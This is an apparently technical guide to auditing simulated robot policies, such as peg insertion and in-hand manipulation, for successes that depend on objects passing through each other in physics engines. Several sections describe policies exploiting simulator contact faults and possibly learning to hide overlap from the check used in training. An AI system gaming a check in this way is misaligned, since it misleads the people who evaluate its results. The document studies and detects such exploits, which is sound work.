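MuJoCo's iterative solver usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, but MuJoCo's contact model allows an exact check of the result. Given the positions, velocities and accelerations, a formula gives the only set of forces consistent with them. With the `fwdinv` flag on, MuJoCo compares these forces with the solver's after every step and stores the difference in `mjData.solver_fwdinv`. A large difference means the solver stopped too far from the solution. The highest value in the baseline rollouts is a practical threshold for "large".

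The number of iterations is less informative because MuJoCo starts from the previous step's forces when these are better than starting from zero, and it may stop without iterating if they are already accurate enough. Reaching the iteration limit in the steps around a deep contact is a warning sign. The optional no-slip pass can also cause a difference, because it changes the friction forces after the main solver has converged.

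In an engine without such a check, the auditor can test the contact rule. After a step, two bodies that push on each other should be separating at least as fast as the solver's target speed. If they fall short by 0.05 metres per second in a 4 ms step, the unfinished solution has left 0.2 mm of extra overlap. A rougher test is to repeat the scene with twice as many solver iterations. If the contact forces change noticeably, the solver had not converged the first time.

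Convergence shows only that the solver solved the problem it received from collision detection. If that problem includes a false contact, solving it more accurately can make the result worse. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket and raised PhysX's position iterations from 10 to 32 and its velocity iterations from 1 to 8, the exit speed rose from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second.

### Refining the simulation

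Next, the auditor reruns the task with a shorter step, more iterations and a tighter tolerance, first changing one at a time and then all together. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated human figures to handle objects, reports enough settings to plan these reruns. Its simulator uses steps of 1/60 of a second, two for each policy action, with 4 position iterations and 1 velocity iteration. The first rerun would halve the step to 1/120 of a second and use four steps per action, so that the policy still acts 30 times a second. The second would double the iterations. The 1 cm rest offset, which keeps objects slightly apart from other bodies, should stay the same because it changes the effective shapes rather than the solver's accuracy.

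In a passive scene the motion is nearly the same each time, so two runs are enough to estimate how much of the depth comes from the step length. If the error is proportional to the step length $h$, the depth that would remain with an infinitely short step is

$$d^* = 2\,d(h/2) - d(h)$$

Suppose the penetration depth is 1.2 mm with a 2 ms time step and 0.8 mm with a 1 ms step. Then $d^*$, the depth extrapolated to a zero time step, is 0.4 mm, and two thirds of the original depth was step error. A third run with a 0.5 ms step should give 0.6 mm. If it doesn't, the error is not proportional to the step and the estimate is unreliable.

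The remaining 0.4 mm could come from the contact's designed softness. MuJoCo's resting-depth formula does not contain the step length, so shortening the step won't remove this part of the overlap, nor will it stop a peg from passing through a wall that is too soft.

Reducing the time step can also make the contact stiffer by accident. MuJoCo's minimum time constant is two steps, so a user who asks for 2 ms with a 2 ms step gets 4 ms. Halving the step lets the time constant fall to 2 ms, which cuts the resting depth to a quarter. The auditor should therefore keep the effective time constant fixed between runs.

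| After refinement | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Depth falls, success rate stays the same | Ordinary solver error |
| Depth falls, success rate falls | Success may depend on solver error |
| Depth stays the same | Designed softness or wrong collision shape |
| Objects leave contacts faster | False contact, or overlap created elsewhere |

### Replaying the actions or letting the policy react

A rerun can replay the recorded motor commands or let the policy observe the changed simulation and choose new actions. A replay tests whether those particular actions would have worked, but it gives the policy no chance to correct itself. Letting the policy react tests how often it succeeds, but cannot show whether one recorded success depended on overlap.

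Tiny numerical differences grow through contact. Suppose a ball with a radius of 10 mm bounces off a fixed round fingertip of the same radius, then travels 100 mm to the next fingertip. If the ball arrives 0.001 mm further to one side in a nearly head-on hit, the contact normal turns by 0.001/20 of a radian and the ball's direction by twice that. After 100 mm, the ball is 0.01 mm off course. Each bounce multiplies the error by ten, so after three bounces it is 1 mm, which is enough for a peg to catch on a rim it would otherwise have cleared.

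Zhou and colleagues could not save the state before an event and restart there, because PhysX does not restore contacts exactly and restarted objects drifted by millimetres to centimetres. Instead, they rebuilt each scene and replayed it from the first step, which reproduced the recording bit for bit. They then changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact.

The late switch matters because a change made from the first step also affects ordinary contacts. When the cap on depenetration speed was applied from the start, it turned both can failures that contained no artifact into successes. A late switch was not possible in the engine with the repaired collision threshold, because the replays left the recorded path thousands of steps before the artifact. The researchers compared success rates there instead.

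A rerun in which the policy reacts needs a control with unchanged physics, because the outcome can change even when the physics doesn't. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the first artifact in 21 failed rollouts of the can task. With a limit on object speed, 15 succeeded, and with unchanged physics, 10 did. Outcomes also varied when complete rollouts were repeated. In two passes over RoboTwin, 46 of 675 shared starting scenes ended differently, and on the can task 15 of 37 scenes had both successes and failures.

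A single changed outcome proves little, so the auditor should compare success rates over many rollouts. With 200 rollouts per setting and a success rate near 65%, the difference between two settings is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Using the same starting scenes for both settings helps, but only scenes with different outcomes help show which setting has the higher success rate. In the comparison of the released and repaired PhysX, LingBot-VA ran on 83 shared scenes. It succeeded only in the repaired engine on eight scenes and only in the released one on two. If the repair had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The result for another policy, HyVLA, was clearer, with 196 successes in 200 rollouts against 179.

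Larger changes to the physics are harder to interpret. Raising the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams increased LingBot-VA's success rate from 74% to 96%, so changing mass or friction can alter the task as well as the fault. Testing in a second simulator can show that a success does not depend on one engine, but a failure in the second could come from differences in friction, motors or shapes.

### Comparing success in shallow and deep rollouts

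If a policy exploits penetration, rollouts with deep penetration should succeed more often than they otherwise would. Tang and colleagues looked for this in their peg-insertion policies, running 5,000 simulated trials for each training method. They calculated success rates under penetration depth limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm, and with no limit. Their best method's success rate stayed between 84.9% and 87.6% across all five conditions.

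The meaning of this result depends on the denominator. If the researchers divided shallow successes by all trials, at most 2.7% of trials succeeded with more than 0.5 mm of overlap. If they divided by shallow trials only, shallow trials succeeded about as often as all trials, and the result doesn't show how many successes were deep. The paper's wording fits both readings, so a report should give the counts.

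Penetration depth can correlate with success for reasons other than an exploit. A peg that never reaches the socket fails without overlapping it, which makes shallow rollouts look less successful. Failed rollouts also run until the time-out, so they have more time to produce a deep contact, which has the opposite effect. The auditor can reduce both effects by counting only rollouts that reached the socket and measuring depth over the same period in each.

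Task difficulty is harder to control for. In RoboLab, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 21.0% of the episodes that the detector flagged and 29.9% of the others. Contact faults may have caused some of that gap, but the flagged episodes may also have come from harder tasks. Comparing rollouts with the same object and starting position helps separate these two explanations.

The order of events is more direct evidence. If the deep contact begins after the peg has reached the bottom, it cannot have caused the insertion. If the peg descends most of the way while too far inside the wall, the overlap could have caused the success, though the peg might also have gone in without it.

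### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a scripted controller and a policy each attempt 200 peg insertions with a clearance of 0.5 mm. Every peg reaches the socket, and the contact loads are similar. For each rollout, the auditor records the peg's maximum penetration into the socket wall over the same period.

Of the 200 baseline rollouts, the three with the deepest penetration reach 0.74, 0.66 and 0.61 mm, and the auditor sets the threshold at 0.61 mm. On average, a new baseline rollout exceeds the third-highest of 200 values 3 times in 201, or 1.5% of the time. Because the threshold is based on only 200 rollouts, the true rate at which baseline rollouts exceed it could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%.

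The policy exceeds the threshold in 30 of its 200 rollouts, where the baseline rate predicts about three. Its outcomes are:

| Greatest depth | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.61 mm | 27 | 3 | 90% | 74–97% |
| 0.61 mm or less | 102 | 68 | 60% | 52–67% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which Abuelsamen recommends for reporting success rates in robot trials. For $s$ successes in $n$ rollouts, with $z$ = 1.96, the limits are

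$$\frac{2s + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{4s(1-s/n) + z^2}}{2(n+z^2)}$$

The deep rollouts succeed 30 percentage points more often, with an interval of about 13 to 40 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But suppose that some sockets have a sloped rim that guides the peg and others have a sharp one:

| Socket | Deep rollouts that succeeded | Shallow rollouts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sloped rim | 26 of 28 (93%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
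| Sharp rim | 1 of 2 | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Nearly all rollouts with deep penetration used the easier socket, where rollouts with shallow penetration succeeded almost as often. The type of socket explains most of the 30-point gap.

A policy may be exploiting overlap even if rollouts with deep and shallow overlap succeed equally often. The deep overlap may occur mainly when the peg is off centre, in rollouts that would have failed without it.

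To settle this, the auditor looks at the 27 deep successes. In 8, the deep contact came after the peg had reached the bottom. In the other 19, the peg made most of its descent while too far inside the wall. The auditor replays these 19 with the contact time constant shortened from 20 to 4 ms, which makes the resting depth 25 times smaller. The change has to start before the peg touches the wall, because a stiffer contact is more likely to throw out an object that already overlaps, as Zhou and colleagues' stress test with cans showed.

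With the stiffer contact, 16 of the 19 pegs stop at the rim and 3 still go in. As a control, the auditor makes the same change in 40 shallow successes, and all 40 still succeed. By Wilson's formula, the stiffer contact alone could cause up to 9% of sound insertions to fail, or about 2 of the 19. At least 14 of the policy's successes therefore appear to depend on overlap.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar control for their cap on depenetration speed. The cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact. Those episodes included 106 successes by LingBot-VA, which gives an upper limit of 3.5% on the share of its successes that the cap would turn into failures.

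### Missed exploits and false alarms

A depth threshold misses some faults and flags harmless contacts. In RoboDojo, another benchmark that Zhou and colleagues audited, a reviewer watched 100 flagged episodes. Physically implausible motion appeared in only 8 of the 62 episodes with contacts shallower than 3 mm, compared with 24 of the 38 with deeper contacts. Flagging only the deeper kinds of contact would raise the share of correct flags from 30% to 65% but miss 29% of the real artifacts.

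Shallow exploits are easy to miss because a thin wall limits the measured depth and a policy can push through a soft wall with little force. The 40 control replays in the example also test for these exploits. All 40 succeeded again, but up to 9% of the shallow successes could still depend on overlap.

Deep overlap can be harmless. Some LIBERO objects started inside the floor or table, and the policy π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes with such starts and in 94.8% of the other 270.

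The true rate can be above zero even when no rollouts are flagged. If 3% of a policy's rollouts would exceed the threshold, the chance of seeing none in 100 is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. In general, $n$ rollouts without a case rule out rates above about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 rollouts to rule out rates above 1%. This bound applies only to faults the detector can find in the tested tasks and settings.

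### Three verdicts

Each suspicious success should receive one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Cleared | The depth fits the load, the clearance and a sound baseline, and the solver converged; or the overlap came too early or too late to matter; or the rollout still succeeds with corrected contact |
| Exploit | Real parts could not have taken the recorded path; the deep contact came before or during the decisive progress; the rollout fails with corrected contact; and the same correction leaves control successes intact |
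| Unresolved | Any other combination, including a faulty baseline, a replay that does not match the recording, or too few rollouts |

In the example, the 8 late overlaps and the 3 pegs that still went in do not count as exploits. The 16 pegs that stopped at the rim do, though the correction itself may have caused one or two of those failures. If the simulator had not allowed an exact replay, all 19 pegs (the 3 that went in and the 16 that stopped) would have stayed unresolved, however suspicious their traces looked.

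The label "exploit" applies to a single rollout. To claim that training favoured the overlap, the auditor must also show that it became more common during training, or that it is more common than in an untrained policy under matching contacts.

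## Using the measurements in training, scoring and published results

Measuring overlap after training lets an auditor reject faulty successes but not prevent them. A developer can use the same measurement during training to reduce what the policy gains from overlap. Tang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with their assembly policies and compared four variants.

### The overlap check in IndustReal

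Tang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push round and rectangular pegs, 8 to 16 mm wide, into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The training methods that had worked for picking up and placing the pegs gave a success rate of only about 12% for insertion. They therefore added a reward based on signed distance, a curriculum that started many episodes with the peg already partly in the hole, and a rule for episodes with overlap. The four variants differed only in the overlap rule.

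The overlap check is a simple version of the mesh calculation described earlier, with 1,000 sample points on and inside the peg. The greatest depth $d$ determines how much the episode's return, meaning its total reward, counts in the next policy update. A filter leaves the episode out of the update if $d$ is above 1 mm. A weight multiplies the return by

$$w = 1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon)$$

where the scale $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the return shrinks. With a scale of 1 mm, for example, the weight is 1 without overlap, 0.54 at 0.5 mm, 0.24 at 1 mm and 0.04 at 2 mm.

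| Variant | Overlap below 1 mm | Overlap above 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full return | Full return |
| Filter only | Full return | Episode left out |
| Weight only | Weighted return | Weighted return |
| Filter and weight | Weighted return | Episode left out |

With the filter alone, an episode with 0.9 mm of overlap receives its full return, while one with 1.1 mm has no effect on the policy. If only the weight is used, a successful episode with deep penetration still receives a small return. Anyone copying the weight should check the sign of the return, because multiplying a negative return by 0.04 makes a deep episode look better. The signed-distance reward avoids this problem because it is the negative logarithm of an average distance, which is positive while that distance is below one metre.

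The policy trained with both the filter and the weight had the success rate reported earlier, between 84.9% and 87.6% whatever the limit on overlap. The other three policies succeeded at most 40% of the time, both at the strictest limit of 0.5 mm and with no limit.

A policy that relied on overlap would score well without a limit on overlap and badly with a 0.5 mm limit. None of the three weaker policies scored well even without a limit, so overlap apparently did not offer an easy way to score well on this task. The combined rule seems instead to help the policy learn. Tang and colleagues designed it so that the policy learns mainly from episodes in which the simulator's predictions are more reliable.

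Oddly, neither the filter nor the weight raises the success rate above 40% alone, yet the two together more than double that, and Tang and colleagues don't explain why. The 5,000 test trials per variant used five random seeds, which varied the tests but apparently, from the description, not the training. That many trials measure one trained policy's success rate to within about a percentage point, but a second training run with the same rule might produce a much better or worse policy. Without several training runs per variant, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the rule.

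Some details also matter for repeating the experiment. The 1 mm filter is nearly twice the clearance, so it lets through paths that no real peg could take, which only the weight discourages. The method description uses the maximum depth, but the list of reward terms gives the mean. It is also unclear how often the check runs during an episode, and a check only at the end would miss a peg that cut through the rim on its way in.

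### What the hardware trials leave open

The policies transferred to a real Franka arm, where the peg policy fully inserted 46 of 60 pegs (77%, with a 95% interval of 65 to 86%). In simulation it fully inserted 88.6%, but the hardware test added position errors of up to 2 mm, twice the training value. Failures came mostly from pegs slipping in the gripper and wedging in the hole.

Tang and colleagues ran no hardware trials with the other three variants, so their results don't show how much the overlap rule contributed to transfer. If a weaker variant succeeded 40% of the time on the real arm and the best one kept its 77%, about 30 trials of each would usually be enough to show the difference.

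Avoiding overlap does not necessarily make a policy gentle. In the hardware comparison by Noseworthy and colleagues, policies trained with the IndustReal method pressed pegs harder than policies trained with a force threshold.

Assembly policies trained in simulation have since improved. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a single policy on one simulated task, inserting a hexagonal peg, and reached a 95.0% overall success rate on eight unseen real insertion tasks. The training used a reward that coordinates alignment with insertion, and smoothed the force signal to stabilize learning. A result like this is good evidence that the policy does not need faulty contact to succeed, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

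### When the policy has trained on the measure

Once training rewards low depth readings, a low reading is weaker evidence of sound contact. The policy may have learned to avoid overlap, or it may have learned to overlap in places the check doesn't cover. Abuelsamen argues more generally that a quantity a policy optimizes cannot also be used to judge it. The survey's example is PhysHOI, a method for teaching simulated people to handle objects. Its reward for imitating recorded motion was highest when the hand never touched the object, because touching it disturbed the motion. The researchers had to add a separate reward term for contact.

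That case concerns an imitation reward, so it supports the objection to overlap penalties only by analogy. But it isn't difficult to find places where a policy could hide overlap from a check like the one in IndustReal:

- The check compares the peg with the socket only. A peg that sinks into the gripper's fingers counts as clean.
- Thin walls limit the measured depth, so a wall thinner than 2 mm never triggers the 1 mm filter.
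- A square peg 16 mm wide and 50 mm long has a surface of about 3,700 square millimetres. Even if all 1,000 points lay on the surface, they would be about 2 mm apart, and a narrow rib on the socket could fit between them.

The objection affects only part of the IndustReal result. The success rate without a depth limit does not use the check, so the policy could not have raised it from below 40% to more than 80% by fooling the check. The claim that nearly all of these successes involved only shallow penetration does depend on the check, because the tests appear to have used the same measure as the training.

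Abuelsamen proposes measuring penetration depth with code that is not used in the reward or the rule for ending an episode. If this second check only sampled new random points on the same peg, it would cover the gaps between the original samples but still miss overlap involving the gripper. A better check would sample both bodies more densely, include every pair of bodies that should not overlap, use the detailed design meshes as well as the collision shapes, and run at every physics step.

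An auditor can also test whether the policy has learned to overlap objects in ways the training check misses, by running the training check and the independent check on policies trained with and without the overlap rule. If the rule lowers the training check's reading much more than the independent check's, part of the measured improvement is probably not real.

Other statistics also help, although they are not fully independent. A policy that keeps its maximum depth low may still press a broad face into a wall, which shows up in the overlap volume or in the share of the descent made with the peg too far off centre. Force is less helpful here because a peg can sink into a soft wall with very little force.

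Hardware is the only check that does not share the simulator's contact model, and a real peg cannot pass through a wall whatever the policy has learned. A failure on hardware means that something did not transfer, but it has many possible causes, as the slipping pegs showed. The developer still needs the simulation records to find out whether overlap was involved.

The same objection applies to force. Pang and colleagues trained PAC-ACT with a penalty on excessive force and then scored it on force. Zhang and colleagues' survey of safe learning describes filters that keep contact forces within limits while changing a policy's commands as little as possible. If such a filter runs during the test, the force results measure the policy and the filter together, and the report should state this.

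Selecting between policies is also a mild form of training. A developer who trains ten policies and publishes the one with the least penetration has optimized penetration depth, even if depth was never in the reward. It is therefore best to leave one check out of the selection and run it only on the final policy.

### What research on robot hands reports

Too much reliance on a trained measure is a rare problem in research on robot hands, because hardly anyone measures overlap. Abuelsamen's survey of October 2026 examined 113 learning methods for such hands. It could determine whether 97 of them addressed how far the hand passes into the object, and 12 did. None of the 113 reported that depth during a rollout in the physics its own policy ran in. D-Grasp came closest, but it calculated overlap volumes afterwards, on meshes the simulator had not used.

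Among 21 methods for turning an object within the hand, none penalized overlap in the policy's reward, although one penalized it earlier, when preparing the reference motions. Three rewarded some aspect of the contact between hand and object, such as a commanded grasp force.

Methods that follow recorded human motion may encourage hard contact. The recordings often place fingertips slightly inside the object, and ARCTIC, a collection of two-handed recordings, deliberately labels such points as touching. A policy rewarded for matching a fingertip position 3 mm inside a cup can increase its reward by squeezing harder than the task requires. TopoRetarget, which adapts human motion to robot hands, limits overlap in the adapted motion and reports its maximum depth and the share of frames where it exceeds 2 mm. But it does not measure overlap again after a policy has tried to follow that motion.

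To check the finding that penetration goes unreported, Abuelsamen reread 25 of the 85 papers recorded as not addressing it and found no missed measurement. Statistically, up to 8 of the 85 could still contain one. The original search also overlooked D-Grasp, the paper most relevant to this finding, and Abuelsamen concedes that the search probably missed others.

The finding applies to hands with several fingers, not to assembly with simple grippers, where Tang and colleagues measured this quantity. Tools for measuring it are evidently available. According to Abuelsamen, NVIDIA's collection of Isaac Gym tasks includes one that calculates overlap and stops policy updates when it exceeds 1 mm, which looks like the IndustReal method.

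### A protocol nobody has run

The depth statistics that Abuelsamen proposes come from 100 simulated rollouts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 standard deviations either side of an average. If the deepest overlap per rollout has a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, its average is known to within 0.3 mm. Each rollout has to count as one observation, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same contact. The protocol also includes at least one rendered rollout, so that readers can see what the numbers describe.

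Very different behavior can produce the same share of frames above 2 mm. Suppose each of the 100 rollouts has 300 frames, and 2% of all frames are above the limit. These 600 frames could come from two rollouts in which the hand was stuck inside the object throughout, or from a six-frame impact in every rollout. Also reporting the number of rollouts that ever exceed the limit would distinguish the two cases.

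The 2 mm limit comes from TopoRetarget. The recorded human grasps in GRAB exceed it on average, but the comparison is loose because GRAB does not specify whether it averages maximum, mean or median depths. As with the force peaks on the chiselling task, the practical answer is to publish the depth of every rollout and let readers apply a limit that suits their own parts.

No one has yet run the protocol, and none of the twelve existing methods compared supplied all the measurements it requires. Abuelsamen suggests starting with one hand and the single task of turning an object within it, and publishing every trial.

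### How a simulator failure became a success

*Learning Dexterous Object Handover* (2025), the source of the handover from a stationary hand, shows how much a result can depend on the way it is counted. Its policy controls an arm with a four-fingered hand that has to grasp the object and carry it away.

The giver never opens its fingers, so the receiver has to pull the object out past them. This is the difficult part of the task, and the receiver avoids it if the object passes through the giver's fingers.

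Abuelsamen traced the 94% success rate, from 100 episodes, to a figure called "Total Success". This total includes episodes in which the object went through the giver's hand, labeled separately as "Indetermination". Recording them separately was good practice, but the information is lost when somebody adds them to the successes and quotes only the sum.

Such episodes are not proven successes or failures, since the receiver might have freed the object anyway. A range is the fair way to report them. If a hypothetical 12 of the 94 successes were indeterminate, the result would be "82 to 94%". A later replay with corrected contact could narrow that range.

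### A model results table

The table below applies this to the invented peg insertions from the worked example, with the same scripted controller and Policy A. Policy B is Policy A retrained with an overlap weight. Each attempted 200 insertions with a clearance of 0.5 mm. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Result | Script | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success | 84% (78–88) | 64.5% (58–71) | 62% (55–68) |
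| Flagged rollouts, overlap above 0.61 mm | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Success, flagged rollouts counted as failures | 83% (77–88) | 51% (44–58) | 60% (53–67) |
| Success, exploits counted as failures | 84% (78–88) | 56.5% (50–63) | 61.5% (55–68) |
| Median of deepest overlap, independent check | 0.31 mm | 0.38 mm | 0.29 mm |
| Median of deepest overlap, training check | 0.30 mm | 0.36 mm | 0.21 mm |
| Deepest overlap in any rollout | 0.74 mm | 1.10 mm | 0.83 mm |
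| Contact time with overlap above 0.5 mm | 0.3% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Contact time with overlap above 2 mm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Peak normal force, median and highest | 14 and 31 N | 17 and 44 N | 16 and 41 N |
| Largest impact impulse | 0.05 N·s | 0.09 N·s | 0.08 N·s |

The settings belong directly below the results:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Engine and solver | MuJoCo 3.9.0, Newton |
| Timing | 2 ms physics step, 20 policy actions per second |
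| Contact softness | Time constant 20 ms, damping ratio 1, impedance 0.9 to 0.95 |
| Geometry | Checksums of the collision and design meshes |
| Depth | Points 1 mm apart on both bodies, every physics step |
| Force | Normal force, unfiltered, every physics step |
| Test for exploits | Replay with the time constant shortened to 4 ms |

All success rates use the full 200 rollouts as the denominator. Dropping Policy A's 30 flagged rollouts (27 successes and three failures) would make the policy look much better, with 102 successes in 170 (60%) rather than 102 in 200 (51%). The row for exploits applies the verdict rules and requires the replays. An evaluator who has not run the replays can still publish the raw rate and the rate with flagged rollouts counted as failures, and the rate in the exploit row will lie between them.

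Policy A has a slightly higher raw success rate than Policy B, but a lower one when exploits count as failures. With 200 rollouts each, chance could explain either gap. The drop from 30 flagged rollouts to 5 is too large to be due to chance, so the retraining did reduce deep overlap, though by less than the training check indicates. The two checks differ by 0.02 mm for Policy A and 0.08 mm for Policy B, which is a reason to look for overlap that the training check missed.

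The row for 2 mm reads zero for all three controllers, including the one with 16 exploits.

Published work so far would fill only parts of this table. IndustReal reports success under several depth limits but no forces, while PAC-ACT reports forces but no depths. Many benchmarks would fill only the first row. Kim and colleagues' survey of robot manipulation warns against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. If nobody measured a quantity, its row should stay in the table marked "not measured", because readers could easily take a missing depth row to mean there was no overlap.
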